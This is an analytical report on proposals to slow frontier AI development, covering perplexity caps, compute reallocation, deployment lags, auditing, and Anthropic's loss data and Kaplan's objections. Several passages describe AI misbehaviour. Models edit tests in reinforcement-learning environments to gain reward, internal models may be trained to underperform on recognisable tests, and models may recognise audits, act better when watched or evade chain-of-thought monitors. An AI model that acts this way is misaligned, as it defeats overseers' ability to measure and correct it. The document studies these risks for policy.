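AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* examines the same problem for limits on the computing power used in training. It concludes that such a limit leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and if progress can catch up with where it would have been.

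Lifland expects Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause to cause a delay of only two or three days, or 5% to 7% of the pause's length, which gives some reason to think that companies could catch up. If the same share applied to a six-month cap, the lasting delay would be 9 to 13 days.

But a six-month cap on every leading company would probably leave less to recover than that. Without the cap, companies would have trained better models during those months and used them for research. Researchers working with older models should discover fewer new methods, so part of the lost progress could not be recovered later.

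Companies would also be less sure how much unused algorithmic progress they had accumulated. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. In one invented example, a design called mixture of experts makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers limited to small runs might discard such a method.

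A perplexity cap does not directly limit the size of a run. Researchers could start a large one, stop it before its loss reached the limit, and learn a lot from the part they completed. Davidson also guesses that companies already measure their algorithmic progress every few months, in a way that means scale-dependence would only slightly slow an intelligence explosion. Some of the unused methods would probably work less well than expected at full size, but it would be unwise to count on most of them failing.

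Regulators have more control over how the cap ends. In the example, they could lower the permitted loss a little each month after month 6, so that capability rose by only one point a month. Level 12 would then arrive in month 15, however many methods companies had saved up. Larsen and colleagues mention this option and the possibility that the limits stay in place. In either case, companies would never use up the overhang quickly.

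Pachocki's successive limits could serve as a gradual release of this kind. The hard part would be holding companies to the limits while they knew how to train much better models. As the overhang grew, companies would gain more by breaking the limits, and thieves would gain more by stealing from those companies.

### Limiting research instead of models

Stein-Perlman concludes that a slowdown has to limit AI research, not just training runs or the capabilities of finished models. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for research, and his second choice is a delay before they use new models for research. He calls restricting the creation of models that are too capable or too risky a "fundamentally bad way to do pacing", and thinks capping perplexity is a bad way to do even that.

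This criticism would also apply to a cap based on a better measure of capability than perplexity, because companies would still accumulate methods under the limit. Lifland likewise argues that pacing works much better when it slows software progress and also delays training runs.

Amodei sees more promise in blocking the training or use of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. One advantage is that a careful company could keep going, whereas a cap on research slows everyone. Westover replies that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The decision to let a company continue would then rest on contested judgements made under heavy commercial pressure.

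Stein-Perlman is right that a limit on finished models doesn't restrict the research that produces progress. But a limit on research doesn't show how capable models have become. If a company made an important discovery with few resources, it could obey the rule and still advance quickly. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues proposed in August measuring capabilities regularly and having regulators tighten or loosen the limits on research in response. Perplexity could be one of those measurements.

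Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that limits on research also leave overhangs. The proposals differ in what builds up and in how quickly a company could use it.

| Proposal | What it limits | What builds up | When a company could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity cap | Base models with lower loss | Untried pretraining methods | After one large training run |
| Compute reallocation | Computing power for capability research | Chips doing other work | Almost at once, but the experiments still take time |
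| Deployment lag | Use of new models for AI research | Finished models better than those doing the research | Immediately |
| Limit on pretraining research | Work on better pretraining methods | Mostly chips and researchers doing other work | Almost at once, but the experiments still take time |

A company that gets its chips back can speed up its research, but it has to resume from where it stopped, while a company with a stock of tested methods can skip that research. In the earlier example, if a compute limit halves growth for six months and companies stockpile no methods, they fall three months behind. If they then use extra chips for research and grow by 1.5 points a month for two months, they still reach level 12 two months late.

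### Moving computing power away from research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research. In its example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The share for research that doesn't improve capabilities, which includes safety research, rises from 4% to 11%. The company therefore keeps its chips in use and can earn money from most of them.

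Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to set up a more durable arrangement. They published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

The proposal relies on research slowing down when experiments get scarcer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the relationship with an equation from Ryan Greenblatt:

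software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Research progress depends on both labour, which supplies ideas, and computing power, which is needed to test them. Reducing research compute from 64% of a company's total to 15% is a 4.3-fold cut. If labour stayed the same, progress would fall to 52% of its former pace, since (15/64)^0.45 = 0.52. But AI systems that do research also run on chips that the cap covers, so labour could fall too. If it also fell 4.3-fold, progress would fall to 23% of its former pace. A company that relied heavily on AI researchers would therefore slow down more than one that relied on people.

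Tadepalli adds that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Taking that into account, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%, and concludes that the evidence favours rules restricting research compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives computing power an even larger role. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete. However, the model treats computing power for experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress. This rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, so the model is a poor guide to the scenario the AI Futures Project most wants to prevent.

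There is also evidence that algorithmic ideas can be developed with less computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing power used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that took significant resources, the computing power required doubled each year. Even so, Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would slow innovation much.

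Barnett's estimates weaken Larsen and Dean's proposal less than they may seem to, because they concern the resources behind individual innovations, while a cap on a company's share would mainly reduce how many projects it could run at once. A leading company with 15% of its chips could still run very large experiments, but it would have to choose among them. Given Barnett's result, there is a risk that it would still pursue the best ideas.

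The amount of computing power that a 15% share allows also grows as companies build data centres. Once a company's computing power had doubled a little more than twice, 15% of it would be as much as 64% is today. Westover suggests a stricter version in which a company could use either no computing power for AI research or at most 10% of the total it had at the end of 2026, a limit that would not grow with the company.

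Tenobrus, whom Mowshowitz quotes, preferred capping perplexity to capping computing power because of gains in efficiency. This is a good objection to limiting the size of training runs, since companies could still use each chip more efficiently. It is a weaker objection to capping research compute, because companies need to run experiments to find those efficiency gains.

A model by an economist at Texas A&M University raises a different doubt, about whether computing power is best taken from research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a regulator who can take computing power for extra safety research from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Yet when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking computing power from customers early cuts that chance to 51%, within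 one percentage point of the result under the best tested rule that also cuts capability research.

If that were right, Larsen and Dean's example would shift computing power in the wrong direction, because customers would get so much more of it. But Gan's regulator can delay each capability only up to a deadline, so the comparison provides little evidence about a slowdown lasting many years. It also depends on whether safety researchers can use extra chips to reduce risk. Lifland and the others at the AI Futures Project doubt that companies are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the research.

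### Checking what the chips are doing

A cap on research compute requires a way to tell capability research from everything else. Larsen and Dean would start by having each company log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which data it used and how many chip-hours it took. Because companies use several kinds of chip, they would convert the hours to a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs.

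The capability category would cover experimenting on algorithms and data, producing training data, training more capable models, and using existing models to help with any of these. Work that improved both safety and capabilities would count as capability research. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capability research. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

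Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set two requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI substantially, even after companies relabel and rearrange their work to avoid the restriction, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. The simplest definition that would meet both requirements counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield think a narrower one is worth developing because it lets companies use the rest of their computing power for safety research and for serving customers.

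They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They also treat activities that need little computation as negligible. Ignoring these activities makes the rule much easier to run, but Barnett's doubts matter most here, because if researchers can find good methods with few chips, the rule will miss some of the work that adds to the overhang.

In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a way around part of the classification problem. A company would have to devote at least, say, 70% of its computing power to customers and 25% to safety research, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. It would also have to publish all the code and results from the safety research, with limited exceptions, so auditors wouldn't need to judge whether the research was really about safety. A company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would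 be giving the improvements to its rivals.

Companies could still cheat by using chips that auditors did not know about. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) judge that the basic version of their scheme is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to evade it. They worry most about computing power outside the company and misclassified capability research. With additional measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of the company's total, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, about a third of the 64% in their example.

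Hidden chips would undermine a perplexity cap too, since a company could train a forbidden model on them and never submit it for testing. Lifland argues that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips requires verifying what they are used for. One of the main attractions of a perplexity cap is that measuring a model's loss is simpler than sorting thousands of research jobs, but this only helps if the auditor knows that the model exists.

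### Making new models wait

The other approach that Stein-Perlman and the AI Futures Project favour would let companies train new models but delay their use in AI research. In their comparison of the two approaches, elifland and romeo distinguish a lag from a freeze. Under a three-month lag, a company could do AI research only with models at least three months old, or with models no more capable than those. Under a freeze, it could never use models above a fixed level of capability for AI research.

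Under a lag, the overhang stays limited unless progress speeds up, because the newest model is always about three months of progress ahead of the models used for research. A freeze lets the overhang grow for as long as companies keep training better models. In both cases, a company that broke the rule could start using its best model for research the same day.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation. One is a waiting period during which a company could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future leading models. The period would begin at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants to distinguish the routine help that AI already gives, such as writing code to filter data, from AI that builds its own successors without human involvement or understanding. He still considers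 a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

Lifland estimates what such waits would do, using the AI Futures Project's model. All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Length of wait | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

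The wait delays the later milestone more because it slows every round in which AI helps build better AI. Even a 14-day wait does better than Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause. However, the estimates assume that companies keep to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model.

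If Amodei's rule applied only to models with significantly greater capabilities, as his wording may allow, a company could introduce a series of slightly better models without any having to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements would add up until a version crossed the threshold.

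Under annawang's version, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and the wait would start on that date. An auditor could later use the hash to check that the model in use was the same one. The wait would last 10 days at first and might later rise to 90. During the wait, the developer could use the model only for safety testing. It could continue training the model, because annawang wants to avoid the algorithmic overhang that comes from delaying training.

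Auditors would also have to check how a company's staff and software were using the model. Lifland points out that they would need to confirm that no internal job was running a restricted model. If the company was already selling the model, auditors would have to make sure that nobody outside was using it for AI research and passing the results back. A company might avoid its own wait by using a rival's newest model.

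Anthropic is adopting a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer extremely inadequate. Häggström assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. The six waits would total 84 days, but the real delay would probably be shorter because the previous model could keep helping with research during each wait. Westover proposes a six-month lag as a stopgap, and the group's August proposal suggested nine months.

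Lifland and colleagues note that a longer lag would also delay the point when AI can sabotage research or train its successor to share its own aims. A compute cap would delay this only by slowing progress in general. However, a cap would start to slow research immediately, while a lag would do little until new models were much more useful than old ones.

For these reasons, elifland and romeo would ideally combine caps and lags. They consider caps about as good as lags or slightly better, so they would support whichever was clearly more feasible. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has argued for restricting the internal use of models instead of reallocating computing power, so a lag may have a better chance at Anthropic, which has already begun to try one.

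### Adding a limit on pretraining research

Larsen and colleagues also suggest a way to keep the perplexity cap but reduce its overhang. Companies would accept a limit on progress in pretraining algorithms as well as on their largest pretraining runs. The AI Futures Project has published a version of this rule that companies could put into practice.

An auditor could use the job logs that Larsen and Dean propose to identify experiments on model designs, training data and other parts of pretraining, then limit them to a small, fixed share of the company's chips. Experiments on safety and customer products could continue. Companies would still have their existing methods, and researchers could still think of new ones, but they would have far less opportunity to find out which new ones worked.

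It would be hard to separate pretraining from post-training because the two overlap so much. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, may help with both, and a company can use a post-trained model to write or select text for pretraining. If auditors followed Westover and Sheffield's preference for counting doubtful cases, they would include such work in the limit. Otherwise a company could continue much of its pretraining research by calling it post-training.

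A narrow limit would also encourage companies to move researchers and chips to post-training. That would shrink the overhang, but Larsen and colleagues fear that post-training could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. A cap on all capability research would restrict more of this work, but it would also burden the companies more.

Adding a limit on research could still preserve much more of the delay after a perplexity cap ends. In the earlier example, suppose the limit meant that companies banked half a point instead of three. If they used it as soon as the cap ended, they would reach level 12 two and a half months late, instead of on the original date.

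## 4 December: Anthropic's data and its objection to limiting pretraining alone

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He also argued that a cap on pretraining alone could make models less safe, because companies unable to improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning. Two days earlier, Larsen and colleagues had called such a cap incomplete but still helpful.

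### Anthropic's loss curve

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese AI news site, gives the values on the chart. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and stayed there through two more Sonnet models. It had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026, with Mythos Preview. The table continues from there and includes each model's score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

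| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November internal model is the most capable one that Anthropic's staff use. It scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. In *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Seth Lifland (not the AI Futures Project's Eli Lifland) compares this gap to the jump from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Another commenter, Aaron Staley, calculates that the same pace would have put a model at about 185 by mid-November, so the new score is roughly on trend.

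Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 can't be compared directly, because the companies used different test files and tokenizers. The slopes aren't directly comparable either, because a tokenizer that produces more tokens from the same text shrinks both the loss and any fall in it. Percentages avoid that problem. Loss fell by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2, and by 17% from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra over roughly the same period. This comparison is still rough, since the two codebases probably have different loss floors and Claude 1 was a weaker model than GPT-4.

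机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview and the November internal model. But Anthropic presumably had unreleased models in earlier years too, so including them only at the end exaggerates the acceleration. Even with that exaggeration, Anthropic's rate only about doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. This difference fits gw's view that OpenAI was catching up after a stall.

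### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. His examples come from both companies.

| Model | Loss (own company's scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
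| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is larger than the gap between Fable 5 and Anthropic's November internal model. A cap could also block the weaker of two models. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have allowed OpenAI to build o3 but not GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A developer can use a base model's loss to estimate its minimum ability, but not to predict how much more ability it will get out of the model later.

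These examples all date from when companies first applied reinforcement learning to reasoning on a large scale. o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's. A company can switch to reasoning models only once, so the examples show that large gains at constant loss are possible, but not that they are still available.

Anthropic's newer figures suggest that smaller gains are still possible with almost no change in loss. The August internal model and Fable 5.2 have losses of 0.238 and 0.237, but Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher.

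One pair of models isn't enough to estimate the share of progress that comes without lower loss, a share Ivanov put at 52% for open-weight models. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how complete the August model's post-training was when the company tested it. The two internal models that score higher than Fable 5.2 also have lower losses, so a limit of 0.237 imposed in August would have allowed Fable 5.2 and ruled out both of them.

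### What Kaplan values in loss, and how a company could spoil it

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Developers can also measure it before the riskier reinforcement learning begins, and it saturates more slowly than benchmarks do.

He also considers it much more informative than the total computing power used to train a model. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for their rules on frontier models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking lawmakers since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. Kaplan thinks a developer with no limits on its internal research could stay at the frontier without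 ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

A cap on the size of training runs would then do little, and a cap on perplexity would work better. This does not weaken the AI Futures Project's proposal to restrict computing power for research. Kaplan says computing power may still be the most important resource in AI development, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

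Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its final model. Larsen and colleagues had raised the same problem with a model that never writes the letter Z, but Kaplan's examples are closer to what an engineer might do. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of pretraining, which noticeably lowers loss. A company could change this final phase and submit a base model with a higher loss, yet end up with a model that is just as capable, or nearly so, after reinforcement learning. It could also add a second training objective, or switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token after another. It might even just leave a mismatch between the format of the test files and that of the training data.

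None of this would affect customers, who never use the base model. A company that wanted a lower score on a broad capability index would have to make its product worse or falsify the result, and Kaplan expects auditors to catch falsification more easily. The argument is weaker for an internal model, which has no customers to disappoint. A company could train it to underperform on recognisable tests while researchers kept using the model's full abilities. Kaplan accepts that regulatory scrutiny might deter companies from gaming loss, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

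### Why more reinforcement learning could be more dangerous

The third objection is that a cap, by ruling out better base models, would give companies a strong reason to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper ones. Companies might also move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, which a rule about pretraining would not cover. Kaplan writes that this "may be a more dangerous path."

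One of his reasons is that companies make mistakes in setting up reinforcement learning. The model practises in environments, each with a set of tasks and a method of scoring attempts. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a short Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has thousands of them. If an environment rewards the model for writing a program that passes its tests, and the model can edit those tests, it can earn the reward by editing them. A little training might leave this habit weak, but a lot would strengthen it and could also teach the model a more general habit of looking for whatever raises the score. 凤凰网 reports Anthropic's view that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

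Pretraining leaves less room for this kind of failure because its objective is simple. The model is scored on how well it predicts text that people wrote, and it can't change that text. A base model may still pick up unpleasant behaviour from its training data, but developers have not spent months rewarding it for circumventing a task.

Kaplan's other reason is that better base models seem to learn good behaviour more thoroughly. Alignment training can cover only a limited number of situations, so the developer relies on the model to apply what it learned to others. A more intelligent base model may work out the principle behind the examples, where a weaker one learns only their surface features. Kaplan supports this with scores from an automated alignment audit of four models post-trained at about the same time. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

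| Model, from smallest base model to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores move in the direction Kaplan expects, falling about 16% from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2. He calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for recognising that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better partly because it knew it was being tested. If larger models recognise tests more often, an audit of this kind will tend to make them look safer whether or not they are.

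The comparison also doesn't test Kaplan's warning about applying more reinforcement learning to the same base model, because it varies the size of the base model instead. Anthropic could test the warning directly by giving copies of one base model different amounts of reinforcement learning and auditing each copy. If the scores got steadily worse with more training, the case against a cap on pretraining alone would be much stronger. Repeating the test with carefully checked environments would show whether the danger comes from reinforcement learning in general or from errors that companies could fix.

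A misalignment score also doesn't measure how much damage a model could do. Fable 5.2 may misbehave less often than Haiku 5.5, but it could do more harm each time it does, because it is better at hacking, planning and research.

Pachocki has the opposite worry, that lower loss may make models harder to monitor. Kaplan acknowledges the evidence for this, some of it from his own company. OpenAI has found that its models can do a wider range of tasks without a chain of thought as loss falls, and has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when instructed to. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also improves the models that developers use as monitors, and he thinks capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted would be riskier.

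The reply holds only if monitors improve as much as the models they watch. Even a much better monitor of written reasoning can miss the important step if the model never writes it down. The monitor could still catch bad actions, but only later. So a cap might preserve a useful way of supervising models while also encouraging training that gives them worse tendencies, and nobody has measured the two effects on a common scale.

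### Incomplete or harmful

Larsen and colleagues considered that a perplexity cap could backfire in two ways, by causing a rush of progress afterwards or by crowding out a better rule. Kaplan's argument adds a third risk, that progress during the cap could be more dangerous even if it were slower, because more of it would come from reinforcement learning.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let f be the share of the blocked pretraining progress that companies recover through extra reinforcement learning. Let r be the risk from each point of capability gained that way, relative to a point gained through pretraining. Leaving aside the value of the extra time, the cap increases risk if

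f × r > 1

For Kaplan to be right, reinforcement learning has to be more than twice as dangerous per point if companies recover half of what they lose, and more than four times as dangerous if they recover a quarter. The value of extra time raises these thresholds further, since researchers could use the months to improve security and monitoring.

The formula assumes that progress in pretraining adds to risk. If better base models made finished models safer overall, despite their greater abilities, a cap would do harm even without any diversion. Kaplan's audit scores are consistent with that possibility but are far from enough to establish it.

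One reason to expect f to be below one is that companies already have an incentive to do all the reinforcement learning they find profitable, so the extra work under a cap would be work they had considered less worthwhile. Another is that post-training may yield less on a base model that no longer improves. But a company that cancels a large pretraining run frees up many chips, and the move from GPT-4o to o3 shows how much a new post-training method can add.

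Larsen and colleagues fear that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which makes Kaplan's objection more serious. Under a cap, companies would build that system with the heavy reinforcement learning that Kaplan distrusts. Because the system might then help train its successors, even a modest increase in score-seeking would matter a great deal.

The AI Futures Project could answer that neither route is safe today, since Lifland doubts that companies will soon know how to align superintelligence. On that view, the difference between scores of 3.19 and 2.67 is small compared with the dangers that remain with every current method, and extra months matter more than a somewhat better-behaved model. Someone who agrees with Kaplan that better pretraining makes alignment easier would value a delay less if it meant giving up that advantage.

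### Whether limits on post-training would settle it

Both sides want more than a cap on pretraining. Larsen and colleagues say a durable slowdown will have to cover other kinds of progress, and Kaplan objects specifically to limiting pretraining alone. Adding limits on post-training would remove much of the disagreement, though the kind of limit matters.

A ceiling on overall capability would not be enough to address Kaplan's concern. Suppose no company could use a model with an AECI above 180. One company might reach 180 with a large base model and moderate reinforcement learning, and another with a small base model and a lot of reinforcement learning. Both models would be allowed, although Kaplan thinks the second is probably less safe. Since small models are cheaper to run, the ceiling could even encourage companies to build the second kind.

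A separate limit on reinforcement learning would address this more directly, but someone would have to define it. The obvious choice is to limit computing power, but a company could stay within that limit by training one model to imitate another's solutions, which achieves some of the same result without reinforcement learning. The boundary would be especially hard to enforce if companies began mixing next-token prediction into the later stage.

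Larsen and Dean's cap on computing power for capability research avoids some of these problems because it counts pretraining and reinforcement learning together. A company could still move chips from one to the other, but the rule would give it no new reason to do so, because the move would not increase its allowance.

The remaining dispute would be about order. The AI Futures Project is willing to begin with pretraining and extend the rule later. If Kaplan is right, companies would start building environments and moving staff to reinforcement learning as soon as the first rule took effect, and they might finish the change before the rule was extended. Committing from the outset to limit both, even with a crude initial limit on post-training, would reduce that risk.

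### Several measures and outside evaluators

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track three other things. The first is the finished model's overall capability, measured with an index such as ECI. The second is its ability to evade monitoring, which developers would test directly. The third is how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of the work people still direct.

These measures cover much of what perplexity leaves out. A capability index would have shown the jump from GPT-4o to o3, and tests of evasion are directly relevant to whether people can supervise a model. But developers can take both measurements only after post-training, when the model already exists and someone could steal or use it. They can measure loss earlier, which is a good reason for Kaplan to keep it.

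Each measure also has weaknesses. Models that recognise tests may hide their ability to evade monitors. Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research at the leading companies vary widely, from about 1.1 times to 1.7 times. ECI depends on benchmarks that go out of date. Anthropic has no score for OpenAI's unreleased model, and in its published comparison it tested Claude in the best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones. A shared rule would need to treat both companies the same way.

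A list of measures isn't yet a limit, either. Someone must decide what happens if loss stays flat while capability rises quickly, or if a model scores well on ability and badly on evasion. A company might emphasise whichever measure looked best. Letting any one measure trigger a pause would be safest, but it would produce more false alarms and make companies less willing to agree to the limit.

For enforcement, Kaplan relies on evaluators who work inside the companies and can test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this, according to 机器之心. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists "employee-like access" for such evaluators among the principles Amodei wants in legislation. This would help fill a gap in OpenAI's plan, which had not specified who would inspect developers. Often only a company's own staff can use its strongest models,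 so evaluators who saw only public products would have missed all three of Anthropic's internal models.

Kaplan also links the measures to Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would give the evaluators time to test a new internal model. An AI-written summary on a Japanese site, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), adds that Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and other developers. It also says that Kaplan calls his evidence preliminary and circumstantial because there is still no reliable science of alignment.

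Early reactions focused more on the data than on the argument about reinforcement learning. Elvis Saravia, a co-founder of the AI education company DAIR.AI, welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish but cautioned that loss does not capture abilities that come mainly from large-scale reinforcement learning. Others called on Google to release its own curve. On 6 December, Lorica argued that two questions deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures: how much of the work of developing new models AI is doing, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

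A commenter called 849 on Seth Lifland's thread objected to Kaplan's stated aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement "without human oversight", arguing that recursive self-improvement by definition means no human is overseeing it. Another commenter, Vivek S, replied that there is no agreed definition and that under some definitions it has already begun. The companies would have to agree on a definition before they could turn Kaplan's measure of AI-driven research into a limit.
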